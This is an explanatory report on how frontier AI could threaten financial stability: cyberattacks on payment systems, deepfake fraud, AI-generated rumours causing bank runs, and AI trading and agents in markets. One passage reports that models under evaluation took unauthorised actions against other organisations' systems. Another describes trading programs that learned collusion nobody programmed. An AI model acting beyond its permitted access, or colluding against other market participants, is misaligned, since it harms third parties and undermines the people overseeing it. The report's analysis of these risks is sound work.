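An attack could do systemic harm by hitting software that many banks share or by disabling a service they cannot do without. The ESRB is most worried about attacks on essential services, including the systems that settle payments and securities trades. A country may have only one system for settling large payments, whereas customers can switch banks.

Banks that the attackers never touched could then run short of cash. Suppose a bank is due to receive £8 billion in a day and pay out £9 billion. Normally it needs £1 billion of its own money to cover the difference. If an attack prevents other banks from sending their payments, it needs £9 billion, even though it has made no losses. It may have to borrow or sell government bonds quickly, and if many banks sell at once, bond prices fall and all of them are worse off. The IMF calls these problems liquidity strains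 and fire sales, and says they could follow if several institutions were hit at the same time. A central bank can lend to banks that are short of cash, as long as its own systems are working.

Attackers may find it easiest to enter the financial system through smaller institutions. The cost of security software, specialists and dealing with regulators doesn't shrink in proportion to a bank's size, so small banks find it harder to afford. The Bank of England is also concerned about small suppliers that serve many firms, and about electricity and telecommunications, which finance can't operate without.

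In the ESRB's most severe scenario, a hostile state deliberately tries to bring down the financial system. It obtains a frontier model, and intelligence agencies wrongly conclude that it will use the model against military and energy targets. Instead, the state secretly gains a foothold in Europe's payment and settlement systems. When it can no longer hide its activity, it attacks them all at once, spreads false information to frighten the public, and leaks the model so that criminals join in. The EU's financial sector suffers severe and lasting damage.

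The scenario shows how an attack could unfold but does not show that it would succeed. The ESRB assumes that backup arrangements fail, and it does not estimate the likelihood of any of its scenarios. In another scenario, a state uses the same kind of model to spy on large European banks. It stays hidden and leaves the financial system running because an outage would reveal the spying. An attacker's motives can therefore matter as much as the model's abilities. Criminals who want ransom or stolen money also need a working payment system.

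### What would decide between a nuisance and a crisis?

The Bank of England's July report identifies three factors that will determine whether frontier AI helps attackers more than defenders. All three are uncertain, so the Bank uses them to build three scenarios.

The first factor is how much further the technology improves. Models are good at some parts of an attack and poor at others, and an attacker who lacks one necessary skill may fail. Progress would help attackers more if it removed the models' weaknesses. Attackers also need only one flaw that defenders have missed, and a bank that repaired 99 per cent of 500 serious flaws would still have five.

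The Bank's second factor is how quickly malicious people get access to the best models. They might steal a model, get around its safeguards or take over a trusted user's account. They might also wait for an equally capable open-weight model, whose safeguards are often easy to remove. Running the most capable models is expensive, but the cost has been falling.

The last factor is how quickly financial firms adapt. Access to the same AI models will not be enough if every repair has to wait for a committee or a slow supplier. Old technology makes this worse, since a bank may know what is wrong with a system but be unable to change it safely.

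In the Bank's best case, AI gains no major new offensive abilities for a while, access spreads slowly and firms adapt well. Large firms, their main suppliers and the most important open-source projects find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, and the backlog of unfixed flaws stays roughly stable. Firms still have to install patches constantly, some of which cause outages, and they divert money from other investments. They may also come to depend on the same few AI companies for their defence, creating a new shared exposure. Attacks on businesses outside finance may leave some of them unable to repay their loans on time, but the effect on banks' balance sheets is limited.

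In the middle case, AI improves further but still cannot reliably carry out fully autonomous attacks on well-defended targets. Large financial firms strengthen their defences, while many smaller firms and suppliers lag behind. The harm comes through suppliers that institutions share. Attackers might break into a supplier, the supplier might shut down as a precaution, or many of its customers might struggle to repair and reconnect their systems at the same time. Any of these could interrupt several institutions at once, even if each large bank had its own backlog under control.

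In the worst case, AI becomes much better at cyberattacks, malicious people get access to it quickly and firms adapt too slowly. The backlog of known flaws grows sharply, including in software that much of the sector uses. Attackers exploit similar weaknesses at several firms, or firms rush to install poorly tested patches. Suppliers can't help all their customers at once. Disruption spreads through payments, trading and settlement, and people lose confidence in the system because nobody can tell how bad the damage is.

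The Bank calls these scenarios indicative and gives no probabilities. The best case has looked less likely on the first factor since July, because Astra reached OpenAI's highest level for cyberattacks within two months. Much less public evidence is available on how well firms are adapting. The survey result of 88 per cent shows that most firms expect a problem, but it does not measure how ready they are.

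Only the first of these factors is a property of the model. The Bank could use a capability threshold to detect when that factor had changed, but a bank could move from the best case to the middle one because its suppliers fell behind, even if the models had not changed.

### Has it done harm?

Cyberattacks were common in finance before frontier AI, but none had caused a systemic crisis. The World Economic Forum's *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns* (2024) quotes an IMF report's finding that cyber incidents "thus far have not been systemic". That remained true through the months after Mythos. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that by 20 May the early fears looked exaggerated, and some security specialists thought the official response had been excessive.

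Defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers, and so far seem to have used them more. Bailey told Parliament in July that people appeared to have used the new models mainly for positive purposes, such as finding and repairing flaws. The IMF says that the specialised software inside banks is harder to attack than open-source programs, because outsiders cannot read its code. None of the flaws that Anthropic described when it announced Mythos was specific to a financial institution.

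The break-in at Hugging Face was one of several such incidents. Martin reports that models under evaluation at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI took unauthorised actions against other organisations' systems. These incidents did not interrupt financial services.

Restricted access has been less reassuring since OpenAI released Astra broadly than it was in April. Restrictions can also keep models from the defenders who most need them. The ESRB reported in July that Anthropic had suspended access to its latest models, citing American export controls, and that this had effectively halted Project Glasswing. If an attacker then stole one of those models, European banks would have to defend themselves with weaker tools than the attacker's.

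Open-weight models are the main reason to doubt that restrictions will hold. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets a June statement by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, to mean that they believe governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities out of malicious hands. Similarly, Spain's central bank, the Banco de España, argued in the spring in *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) that even if Mythos turned out to be no better than its rivals, the likely arrival of several such tools would make them widely available.

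The Bank of England cites AISI evidence that open-weight models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If the same lag applied to hacking, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would become available for anyone to download between August and December 2026. Attackers might not have to wait that long, because with a slightly weaker model that is cheap to run, they can make up for some of the difference by making more attempts.

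A lag of four to eight months gives defenders about 17 to 35 weeks. The bank in the backlog example needed 80 weeks from the start of the surge to clear its list, so attackers would have the tools long before it finished, but it could use the head start to fix the most serious flaws. The authorities were mostly warning about what would happen once models comparable to Mythos spread. The doubters are right that Mythos did not cause a crisis in its first months, but access was limited then, so this is weak evidence against the warning.

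### What would stop it?

Much of the official advice to firms is to do ordinary security well. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends installing security updates promptly, controlling who can reach which systems and preparing to recover from an attack. In a May statement, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury also asked firms to consider automated defences that can respond as quickly as an AI-driven attack. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reports that in November the regulators described good practices for coping with the shorter time between a flaw's discovery and an attack, but did not make them binding.

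Some attacks will succeed anyway, so the damage also depends on how far an intruder can get. Adrian and colleagues recommend limiting what they call the "blast radius". For example, if a bank separates its payment system from its office computers, someone who breaks into a clerk's machine cannot go on to stop payments. The IMF acknowledges that such barriers are costly and complicated. Each bank may also spend too little on them because, as with the externality behind banking crises, some of the benefit goes to other banks that do not pay.

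British authorities have been rehearsing for a larger failure. In October, an industry group simulated the loss of a global cloud computing provider. The authorities planned a December exercise on how they would coordinate if several incidents involving frontier AI happened at once, and the Bank's test of financial firms will follow in 2027. Until then, there is little direct evidence of how the sector would cope with simultaneous attacks involving frontier AI. Regulators are also gaining powers over critical third parties, whose systems banks cannot repair themselves.

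The Bank is considering whether the most important services need stronger recovery measures. One option is for a bank to practise rebuilding its systems from scratch in an isolated environment, in case an attacker corrupts both the originals and the backups. Another is a stand-in facility that would provide a minimum level of service while the main system was down. With either option, people could keep making essential payments after a break-in, regardless of which AI model had found the flaw, though neither would prevent the break-in itself.

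## Can fraud and false information destroy trust in banks and payments?

Criminals can steal money by deceiving a bank's customers, without breaking into its computers. Payment fraud happens millions of times a year, and nearly all of it does only local harm. It could become systemic if banks could no longer tell who was requesting payments and had to delay or refuse many ordinary ones. False information could also cause systemic harm without any theft, by frightening depositors into a run on a sound bank.

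### How much do people lose, and how much of it involves AI?

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts reported losses from internet crime in 2025 at $20.9 billion, 26 per cent more than the year before. Fraud losses reported to the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, came to $15.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, which relays the agency's warning that people report only a fraction of their losses. The two totals probably overlap because the FTC's data include reports from other government agencies.

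In 2025 the FBI began counting complaints that mentioned AI. It received 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3 per cent of all reported losses. Investment scams accounted for 71 per cent of the $893 million. Fraudsters used AI to hold thousands of different conversations with potential victims and to fake celebrity endorsements. Email frauds against businesses cost $3 billion, but only $30 million of that was in complaints that mentioned AI. Scams that used cloned voices to imitate relatives in distress accounted for about $5 million.

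These figures depend on what victims noticed. The FBI thinks many don't realise how far AI was involved, and this undercounting will get worse as deepfakes become harder to spot. The figures may also exaggerate AI's importance, since a fraud that involved AI might have worked without it. The true share could be well above or below 4.3 per cent.

The Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group, adjusts the FBI's data for under-reporting in *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). It estimates total losses at $148 billion and losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Both estimates are about 7.1 times the FBI's figures, so they are not separate evidence of AI's share.

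European totals vary even more. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) gives €4.2 billion for 2024 across the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). ASIS International's *Fraud Now Fastest Growing Area Organized Crime*, an article about a report by the EU police agency Europol, gives $64.1 billion in losses from cyber-enabled fraud in the EU in 2025. The two figures can hardly measure the same thing. According to Riehle's summary, Europol judges that generative AI makes scams more convincing and personal, and that autonomous systems will greatly increase their scale.

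Britain has some of the most detailed figures on fraud. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) reports that losses rose 4 per cent to £1.28 billion in 2025, across 4.06 million cases. Of this, £576 million came from authorised fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending the money themselves.

The table compares these losses with payment volumes and American bank profits. The payment volumes include those in Pay.UK's *Annual summary of payment statistics 2025* (2026). The profits come from the *Fourth Quarter 2025 Quarterly Banking Profile Opening Statement* of the FDIC, the agency that insures American bank deposits.

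| Losses | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| UK authorised fraud, 2025: £576 million | Faster Payments, Britain's instant transfers: £4.84 trillion | 0.012% |
| Fraud on UK cards, 2025: £595 million | Spending on those cards | 0.057% |
| Payment fraud in the European Economic Area, 2024: €4.2 billion | Value of all payments | 0.002% |
| Reported to the FBI, 2025: $20.9 billion | US bank profits: $295.6 billion | 7.1% |
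| AI-related part of the FBI total: $0.9 billion | US bank profits | 0.3% |
| Consumer Federation of America's estimate, 2025: $148 billion | US bank profits | 50% |

The comparison with profits overstates the danger to banks, because customers bear much of the loss. In the European Economic Area, customers bore about 85 per cent of losses on credit transfers in 2024, according to FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024*. Even refunding the whole $148 billion would cost American banks half of one year's profits. Fraud would have to grow far larger before the stolen money itself threatened the banking system.

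People might stop trusting payments long before that, but there is little sign that they have. The value of Faster Payments rose by 14 per cent in 2025. British losses to authorised fraud rose by 19 per cent, so losses per £1,000 sent rose only slightly, from 11.4p to 11.9p. In the United States, payments between individuals over the main network for bank transfers grew by about 20 per cent, according to Nacha's *2025 ACH Network Volume and Value* (2026). Some people may distrust the system but keep using it because they have no good alternative, but that is not yet systemic harm.

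### What if a face or a voice proves nothing?

European rules require "strong customer authentication" for many electronic payments. The customer must provide at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; or something they are, such as a fingerprint. A deepfake attacks only the last kind. Even a perfect imitation of the customer's face doesn't provide the secret key stored in their phone.

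Banks are most exposed when they have no trusted device to check, for example when someone opens an account or reports a lost phone. They may then have to rely on documents, a selfie or a voice. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud detection, write in UK Finance's report that criminals already use deepfakes to open accounts. Some use "selfie injections", feeding a false image into the bank's app in place of the camera's picture. Europol warned in 2025 that criminals could make deepfakes from harvested photos and use AI to create fake fingerprints, according to Biometric Update's *Europol IOCTA cybercrime report reveals growing use of AI models*.

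The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank concluded in December 2025 that strong authentication still worked against the frauds it was designed to stop. They were more worried about criminals who manipulate the payer. The identity check can work perfectly in these frauds, because the real customer passes it and sends the money to a fake investment company. Other criminals persuade customers to read out the passcodes their banks send them.

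In Britain, losses to criminals posing as bank staff or the police fell to £55.5 million, the lowest since 2020, and losses to criminals posing as company bosses, as in the Arup case, fell to £5.6 million, the lowest since 2021. But losses to fake sellers, investments and lovers, and to offers that require a fee in advance, rose by 35 per cent to £437 million. The fall in impersonation losses suggests that AI imitations are not overwhelming British banks' checks.

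That evidence is limited because victims can take years to discover an investment or romance scam, so some cases counted in 2025 began earlier. In the United States, however, reported losses to impostors reached $3.5 billion in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, and fake banks were the costliest of the fake businesses. The FTC does not attribute the increase to AI, and inflation, cryptocurrency and better reporting may all have contributed.

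Identity fraud could still interfere with ordinary payments if banks had to become much more suspicious. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, 100 of which are fraudulent. Its software catches 90 of the frauds and wrongly stops 1 per cent of genuine payments, or about 10,000. If checking each stopped payment takes ten minutes, the bank needs about 210 people working eight-hour days.

Now suppose AI helps criminals make their payments look more ordinary. The bank makes its software stricter to keep catching 90 frauds, and the software now stops 5 per cent of genuine payments. Checking about 50,000 payments a day takes about 1,040 people. Five times as many honest customers have to wait, even though the number of frauds has not changed.

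Faster Payments carried about 13 million single immediate payments a day in 2025. If British banks held 5 per cent of them for checks, they would delay 650,000 payments a day in a system that normally delivers money within seconds. Regulators could therefore learn more about systemic risk from the number of genuine payments that banks delay than from total fraud losses.

Banks can replace some failed checks without holding more payments. They can rely on keys stored in a customer's device, compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account, or call the customer back on a number already on file. UK Finance describes a system that gives banks live warning signals from mobile networks, and BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin recommend looking for unusual behaviour even when the login is correct. In-person checks are harder to expand. In 2025, a British scheme in which branch staff call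 the police about suspected fraud led to 12,034 emergency calls and prevented £58.8 million of losses, or about £4,900 a call.

Refunds can preserve trust when the checks fail. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) explains that Britain has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse many victims of authorised fraud since 7 October 2024. Victims got back 88 per cent of losses covered by the rules in the first year. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* reports that the figure for all authorised fraud in 2025 was 61 per cent. It is lower because the rules do not cover every case. A victim who gets a refund has less reason to abandon online banking. But the rules also give banks a stronger reason to stop suspicious payments, so a badly designed scheme could cause payment delays.

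The Arup case shows that AI can be used for identity fraud and that this has caused actual harm, which answers the first two of the four questions. Such fraud could plausibly cause systemic harm by creating delays at many banks at once, but nobody has shown that payments are close to that point. Banks can stop much of the damage by changing what they accept as proof.

### How a rumour can break a sound bank

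Bank runs are better understood than breakdowns of identity checks. Suppose a bank owes its depositors £10 billion. It has £2 billion in cash and has made loans worth £9 billion. The bank is sound because its assets exceed its debts by £1 billion. It can pay out 20 per cent of deposits at once.

Depositors have no reason to hurry if they expect 5 per cent of the money to leave. But if they expect 25 per cent to leave, they know the bank will run out of cash and have to sell loans quickly, and buyers might pay only 75p for each pound of loans. Selling all the loans would then raise £6.75 billion. Adding the bank's £2 billion of cash makes £8.75 billion, which is £1.25 billion less than the £10 billion needed to repay everyone. Each depositor therefore does best to withdraw before the others, and their fear that the bank will fail leads to withdrawals that make it fail.

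The bank's loans are the same in both cases, and only the depositors' expectations differ. A rumour can therefore cause a run without convincing people that the bank is unsound. Someone who knows that a video is fake may still withdraw their savings if they think other people will believe it. Likewise, a denial reassures depositors only if they think others have seen it and believe it too.

Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours, according to a Reuters report carried by the Cyprus Mail, *AI generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025). That was about a quarter of its deposits. Unlike the sound bank in the example, it had lost heavily on bonds, and most of its deposits were above the $250,000 limit for federal insurance, so its customers had good reason to worry.

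Social media may have made the run faster. A commentary in Lawfare says the Financial Stability Board found that manipulation on social media influenced whether depositors withdrew their money and how quickly. That effect is hard to separate from the effect of true bad news, which also spreads online. The case shows how little time a bank may have to respond, but it does not show that a false story could bring down a healthy bank.

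### Would depositors act on a rumour made by AI?

In a 2025 British study, the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper used generative AI to make false headlines, websites and social media posts suggesting that customers' money was not safe. Tech Monitor reports that they polled 500 UK residents. After seeing the material, 60.8 per cent said they were likely to move their money (33.6 per cent extremely likely and 27.2 per cent somewhat likely). About 80 per cent said they were likely to share it, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025).

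The researchers then estimated how much money such a campaign might move. They projected that 1,000 adverts would lead at least 405 people to withdraw an average balance of £8,267:

405 × £8,267 ≈ £3.3 million

They raised the estimate to £10.7 million after allowing for people who shared the story. They also calculated that £10 of advertising could move as much as £1 million. At that rate, £20,000 of advertising could move £2 billion, which is all the cash held by the bank in the example.

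That is hard to believe, because people answering a survey look at the material they are given, whereas people on social media scroll past most adverts. Saying "I would move my money" is also easier than moving it, which means opening another account or trusting another bank. If 40 per cent of the example bank's customers acted, they would withdraw twice as much as it could pay, but if 1 per cent acted, they would withdraw a twentieth of what it could pay. The bank's survival depends on which percentage is closer to the truth, and we cannot tell that from the survey.

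A small response could still matter if other depositors noticed it. A fake story might persuade 1 per cent of depositors to withdraw their money, and real pictures of them queuing might persuade many more. AI makes it easier to try many stories until one spreads. In one of the study's tests, a program generated 1,000 tweets in under a minute. Criminals with stolen customer data could also target the people most likely to act on a story.

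The OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) classifies the danger of AI-driven bank runs as a hazard rather than an incident, because the news coverage described no run that AI had caused. For bank runs, the answers to the first three questions are almost the reverse of those for identity fraud. The route from a bank run to systemic harm is well established, but nobody has shown that an AI-made rumour can start a run, and no run is known to have started that way.

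In May 2023, a false image that appeared to show an explosion near the Pentagon spread quickly on Twitter and moved the US stock market. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by at most about 0.3 per cent and recovered within minutes.

The quick recovery is only partly reassuring about banks. Anyone near the Pentagon could see that it was not on fire, but outsiders cannot look at a bank and see whether its loans are good. Share prices also recover more easily than deposits, because investors who realize a story is false can profit by buying shares while they are cheap, which pushes the price back up. A depositor who realizes the story is false earns nothing extra by leaving money in the bank and may lose some if others panic.

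### What would stop a run?

Deposit insurance removes most people's reason to join a bank run. The average balance in the British study was less than a tenth of the £85,000 that the UK's deposit guarantee covered at the time, so a typical customer could have left the money in the bank without risking a loss. The respondents' answers suggest that some people don't know this, or fear a delay in getting their money back.

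Insurance helps less when large uninsured depositors hold most of the money. If insured customers held half the deposits in the example and stayed put, uninsured customers would have to withdraw 40 per cent of their money to use up the bank's cash. If uninsured customers held 90 per cent of deposits, withdrawing about 22 per cent would be enough. These customers are often companies, and a forged message from an investor or adviser they trust could be a more effective way to reach them than mass advertising.

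The American deposit insurance fund held $153.9 billion at the end of 2025, according to *US Banks Gain in Key Metrics Despite Profit Dip, FDIC Says* (Johnson and Ambriz, 2026). The FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile Fourth Quarter 2025* puts the fund's reserve ratio at 1.42 per cent, or $1.42 for every $100 of insured deposits. That can pay for a number of bank failures but not for a general collapse, so depositors also rely on the government to back the fund.

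If a central bank lent the example bank £5 billion against its loans, the bank could pay out £7 billion, or 70 per cent of its deposits, without selling anything. Depositors who knew this would have much less reason to leave. But the bank has to prepare the loans it will offer as security beforehand, because customers can withdraw through Faster Payments at any time. Silicon Valley Bank had not prepared to borrow on the scale it needed. After it failed, the American authorities protected all its depositors, including the uninsured, and the Federal Reserve offered other banks loans on generous terms.

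Banks could slow withdrawals, as they do when they suspect fraud, but customers whose payments are on hold may not be able to tell whether the bank is protecting them from criminals or has run out of cash. During a wave of AI-enabled fraud, stricter checks could therefore make a false rumour about a bank more believable.

Central bank lending works best when a rumour is entirely false, because the targeted bank has good loans to offer as security and the central bank can lend to it at little risk. A rumour that exaggerated a real weakness would be more dangerous, because officials would need time to work out how much of it was true and the targeted bank could not honestly deny all of it.

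## Can AI trading and AI agents destabilise markets?

A market can fall because trading programs are selling to one another, even without the frightened customers that a bank run needs. Two failures of trading software show how such trouble can spread, as in 2010, or stop at one firm, as in 2012. Neither involved modern AI. AI could make the next failure worse if it makes trading programs more alike, lets them learn strategies that nobody wrote, or moves money before anyone can intervene.

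### The Flash Crash

American share prices were already down about 4 per cent on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, partly because of worries about Greek debt. In a joint report that September, the two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed what happened next.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, whatever the price.

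High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. At 2:41 they started selling as well, and the price fell by 3 per cent in four minutes. They passed the same contracts back and forth, which increased trading volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent.

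At 2:45:28, an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. By then, traders who had bought the cheap futures were selling shares to offset them, and other firms had paused their trading programs because the prices looked wrong. So few genuine offers remained that some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Most shares were back near their earlier prices by 3 p.m. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices that differed by over 60 per cent from the shares' earlier prices.

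American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much he contributed to the 2010 flash crash is disputed.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in American shares. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders and missed the eighth. The new software reused an old switch. On the eighth server, that switch still turned on a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function sent small orders to fill a customer's large one, but it could no longer detect when the large order had been filled.

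From about 8 a.m. on 1 August 2012, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which made those servers do the same.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then it had turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. It held $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. Investors rescued it with $400 million within days, and a rival took it over the following year.

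The Flash Crash spread because other firms' programs reacted to falling prices by selling or withdrawing from the market. It reversed because nothing had happened to the companies whose shares were falling, so anyone who bought at the bottom made a quick profit. Knight's faulty software also moved prices, by more than 10 per cent in 37 stocks, but rival firms did not use that software and could profit by taking the other side of Knight's trades. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, which left Knight with nearly all the loss.

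The Flash Crash is the better guide to systemic risk from AI because the fund's program did what its users had told it to do, and testing it alone might have revealed nothing wrong. *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, 2026) predicts that future flash crashes will come less from coding errors than from many AI systems reacting to the same information at the same time.

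### Will similar models sell together?

Even a little similarity between traders can matter a great deal. Suppose that 100 funds each either buy or sell $10 million of shares on a given day, with equal probability. If they decide independently, most of the trades cancel out. The typical imbalance (the standard deviation) is

$10 million × √100 = $100 million.

If all 100 use the same model and it always gives them the same answer, the imbalance is $1 billion. Now suppose that the funds use different models whose decisions have a correlation of only 0.1. The typical imbalance is

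$10 million × √(100 + 100 × 99 × 0.1) ≈ $330 million.

The market has to absorb more than three times as much one-sided trading as before, even though no fund is trading more and the connection between any two funds is barely noticeable.

Nobody knows how correlated the decisions of AI trading models are in practice. Researchers have found that language models often give the same wrong answers to exam questions, but they disagree about how much of this happens just because the questions are hard. Trading firms also give their models different data, instructions and risk limits, which could make their trades less alike.

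In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee tested whether language models copy other traders, using an experiment adapted from earlier research with people. Traders take turns to buy or sell an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each sees the earlier trades and a private clue about its value that is right 70 per cent of the time. The price rises after a purchase and falls after a sale.

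Suppose that the first two traders buy. If both followed good clues, the asset's expected value, and so its price, is

100 × 0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84.

The third trader has a bad clue, which cancels one of the good ones and leaves an expected value of 70. The price is 84, so the sensible choice is to sell rather than copy the crowd and buy.

Hansen and Lee found that the models followed their private clues more often than people did, and so herded less. But copying earlier traders can be sensible, for example when they know something that the price does not yet reflect. When told to maximise their profits in a situation like that, the models could be led to herd.

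These results are reassuring about panic and imitation, which have caused plenty of trouble among human investors, but less so about the danger Adrian describes. Each trader in the experiment received a separate clue, whereas real models may all process the same central bank statement at once. If it leads them all to sell, they will do so together without copying one another.

A newer experiment may come closer to testing this. In June 2026 the BIS announced a simulated market, built with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, in which language models manage portfolios. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a controlled comparison of these models with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to learn how the models interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. A summary sheet, also titled *Project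 Logos*, adds that they will look for amplification under stress and test ways to change the models' behaviour.

*Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reported in April that the Bank was focusing on herding that could make sell-offs worse. The work was still under way in November, and the Bank has not published any figures from it showing whether AI portfolio managers herd more than human ones.

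### Collusion that nobody programmed

Learning programs may also come to compete less because it earns them more. Suppose two traders know a share is worth £12 more than its current price, and every 1,000 shares they buy between them raises the price by £1. For simplicity, both pay the final price.

| What the traders do | Rise in price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Compete, buying 4,000 shares each | £8 | £16,000 each |
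| Hold back, buying 3,000 each | £6 | £18,000 each |
| One holds back at 3,000, the other buys 4,500 | £7.50 | £13,500 and £20,250 |

Both traders earn more if both buy less, but each could make an extra £2,250 by cheating. If the other trader responds by competing for the next two rounds, the cheater loses £4,000 in those rounds and ends up worse off. The threat of punishment can therefore keep both of them buying less. Everyone else is left with a less accurate price, £6 below the share's true worth instead of £4.

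Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied whether trading programs could learn to cooperate without being told to and without communicating. In their simulated market, the programs act as speculators with private information and trade repeatedly. Through reinforcement learning, each program tracks how much different actions have earned in different situations and increasingly chooses the ones that have earned the most.

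The trading programs still learned to react too weakly to their information and earned more than they would have by competing. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on trading, describes two ways this happened. One is the threat of punishment, which works only if prices are not too efficient and the speculators' information advantage is not too large. The other, which Dou, Goldstein and Ji call "artificial stupidity", needs no threat and persisted even when prices were efficient. A program might make a large trade, lose money through bad luck and stop trying large trades. If its rivals learn to do the same, they all trade too cautiously and profit from it.

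Simpler settings produce similar results. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) showed that even basic programs that do not plan ahead or try to punish anyone can learn to coordinate, because each one's experiments affect what the others learn. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) simulated two firms using programs to price competing products. The programs could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds. In 36 per cent of the simulations, they had learned punishments that made it unprofitable to undercut the other firm for a single round.

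50,000 rounds would take just over two trading days if each round lasted a second, and about 200 years if each lasted a day. Firms would probably train their programs in simulations first, so collusion in real markets depends on whether what they learn there carries over. Frick's simulated customers also behaved predictably. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of the research, points out that some earlier results disappeared when researchers added random noise, and that better learning could make collusion harder. Financial markets are very noisy, which can make cheating harder to spot, but the "artificial stupidity" that Dou, Goldstein and Ji found does not depend on spotting it.

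Collusion would usually cost other investors money without causing systemic harm, because people could still trade. It would become more dangerous if cautious trading left too few buyers when many people needed to sell. Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, raised a more worrying possibility in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), which asked whether firms' use of AI could threaten financial stability. According to a summary by Regulation Tomorrow (2024), he warned that a trading program might learn that it can profit by making a shock worse. For example, it could sell early in a fall, push the price down further and buy back more cheaply.

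In November 2026, Hall was still worried about the risks of collusion, greater volatility and a loss of liquidity (the ability to trade quickly without moving the price much), according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). So far, the evidence for AI collusion in financial markets comes from simulations.

### Money that moves without people

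In its November 2026 assessment of financial stability, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that widespread use of AI agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Banks and regulators would have less time to respond, even if every agent was doing what its owner wanted.

The bank in the earlier example had £10 billion of deposits and £2 billion of cash. Suppose customers holding 30 per cent of the deposits let agents move their savings wherever they earn the most interest. A rival raises its rate slightly, and the agents move £3 billion within an hour. The bank runs out of cash, although nobody has spread a rumour or doubted that it was sound. Today many of those customers would never notice the better rate, or would take weeks to act on it. Banks rely on that inertia when deciding how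 much cash to hold.

Agents do not yet have this much control. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June that people had mostly used shopping agents for recommendations and still made the payments themselves. Companies were working to automate payment too. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) lists the questions this raises, including how a customer authorises an agent to make many payments and who is liable when one goes wrong. The Bank's committee considers liability and compensation unresolved. Some financial institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts.

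Breeden thinks that requiring a person to approve everything an agent does is unlikely to be realistic. A simple calculation supports her view. An agent that makes one trade a second makes 23,400 in a normal American trading day. If a person needs 30 seconds to check each trade, the firm needs 30 people to supervise one agent, and the checks would make the agent much too slow to be worth using. The alternative is to set limits in advance and watch for unusual behaviour, but then a person may not see a mistake until after the agent has made it.

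British regulators have started to decide who would be responsible. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies could come under financial regulation if their agents arrange loans, help make payments or invest for consumers. The FCA's *The Mills Review* argues that as AI moves from recommending to acting, risks shift from harm within one firm towards harm across the system. That seems right for agents that many people use, so regulators have reason to track how widely each agent is used as well as how well it performs.

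### How much do firms let AI decide?

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey with the FCA, gives the best available picture of AI use in UK finance. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms replied and 105 of them answered the detailed questions about agents. Firms could report more than one kind of use.

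| What the firm lets an agent do | Share of firms | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Support a decision that a person makes | 80% | 84 |
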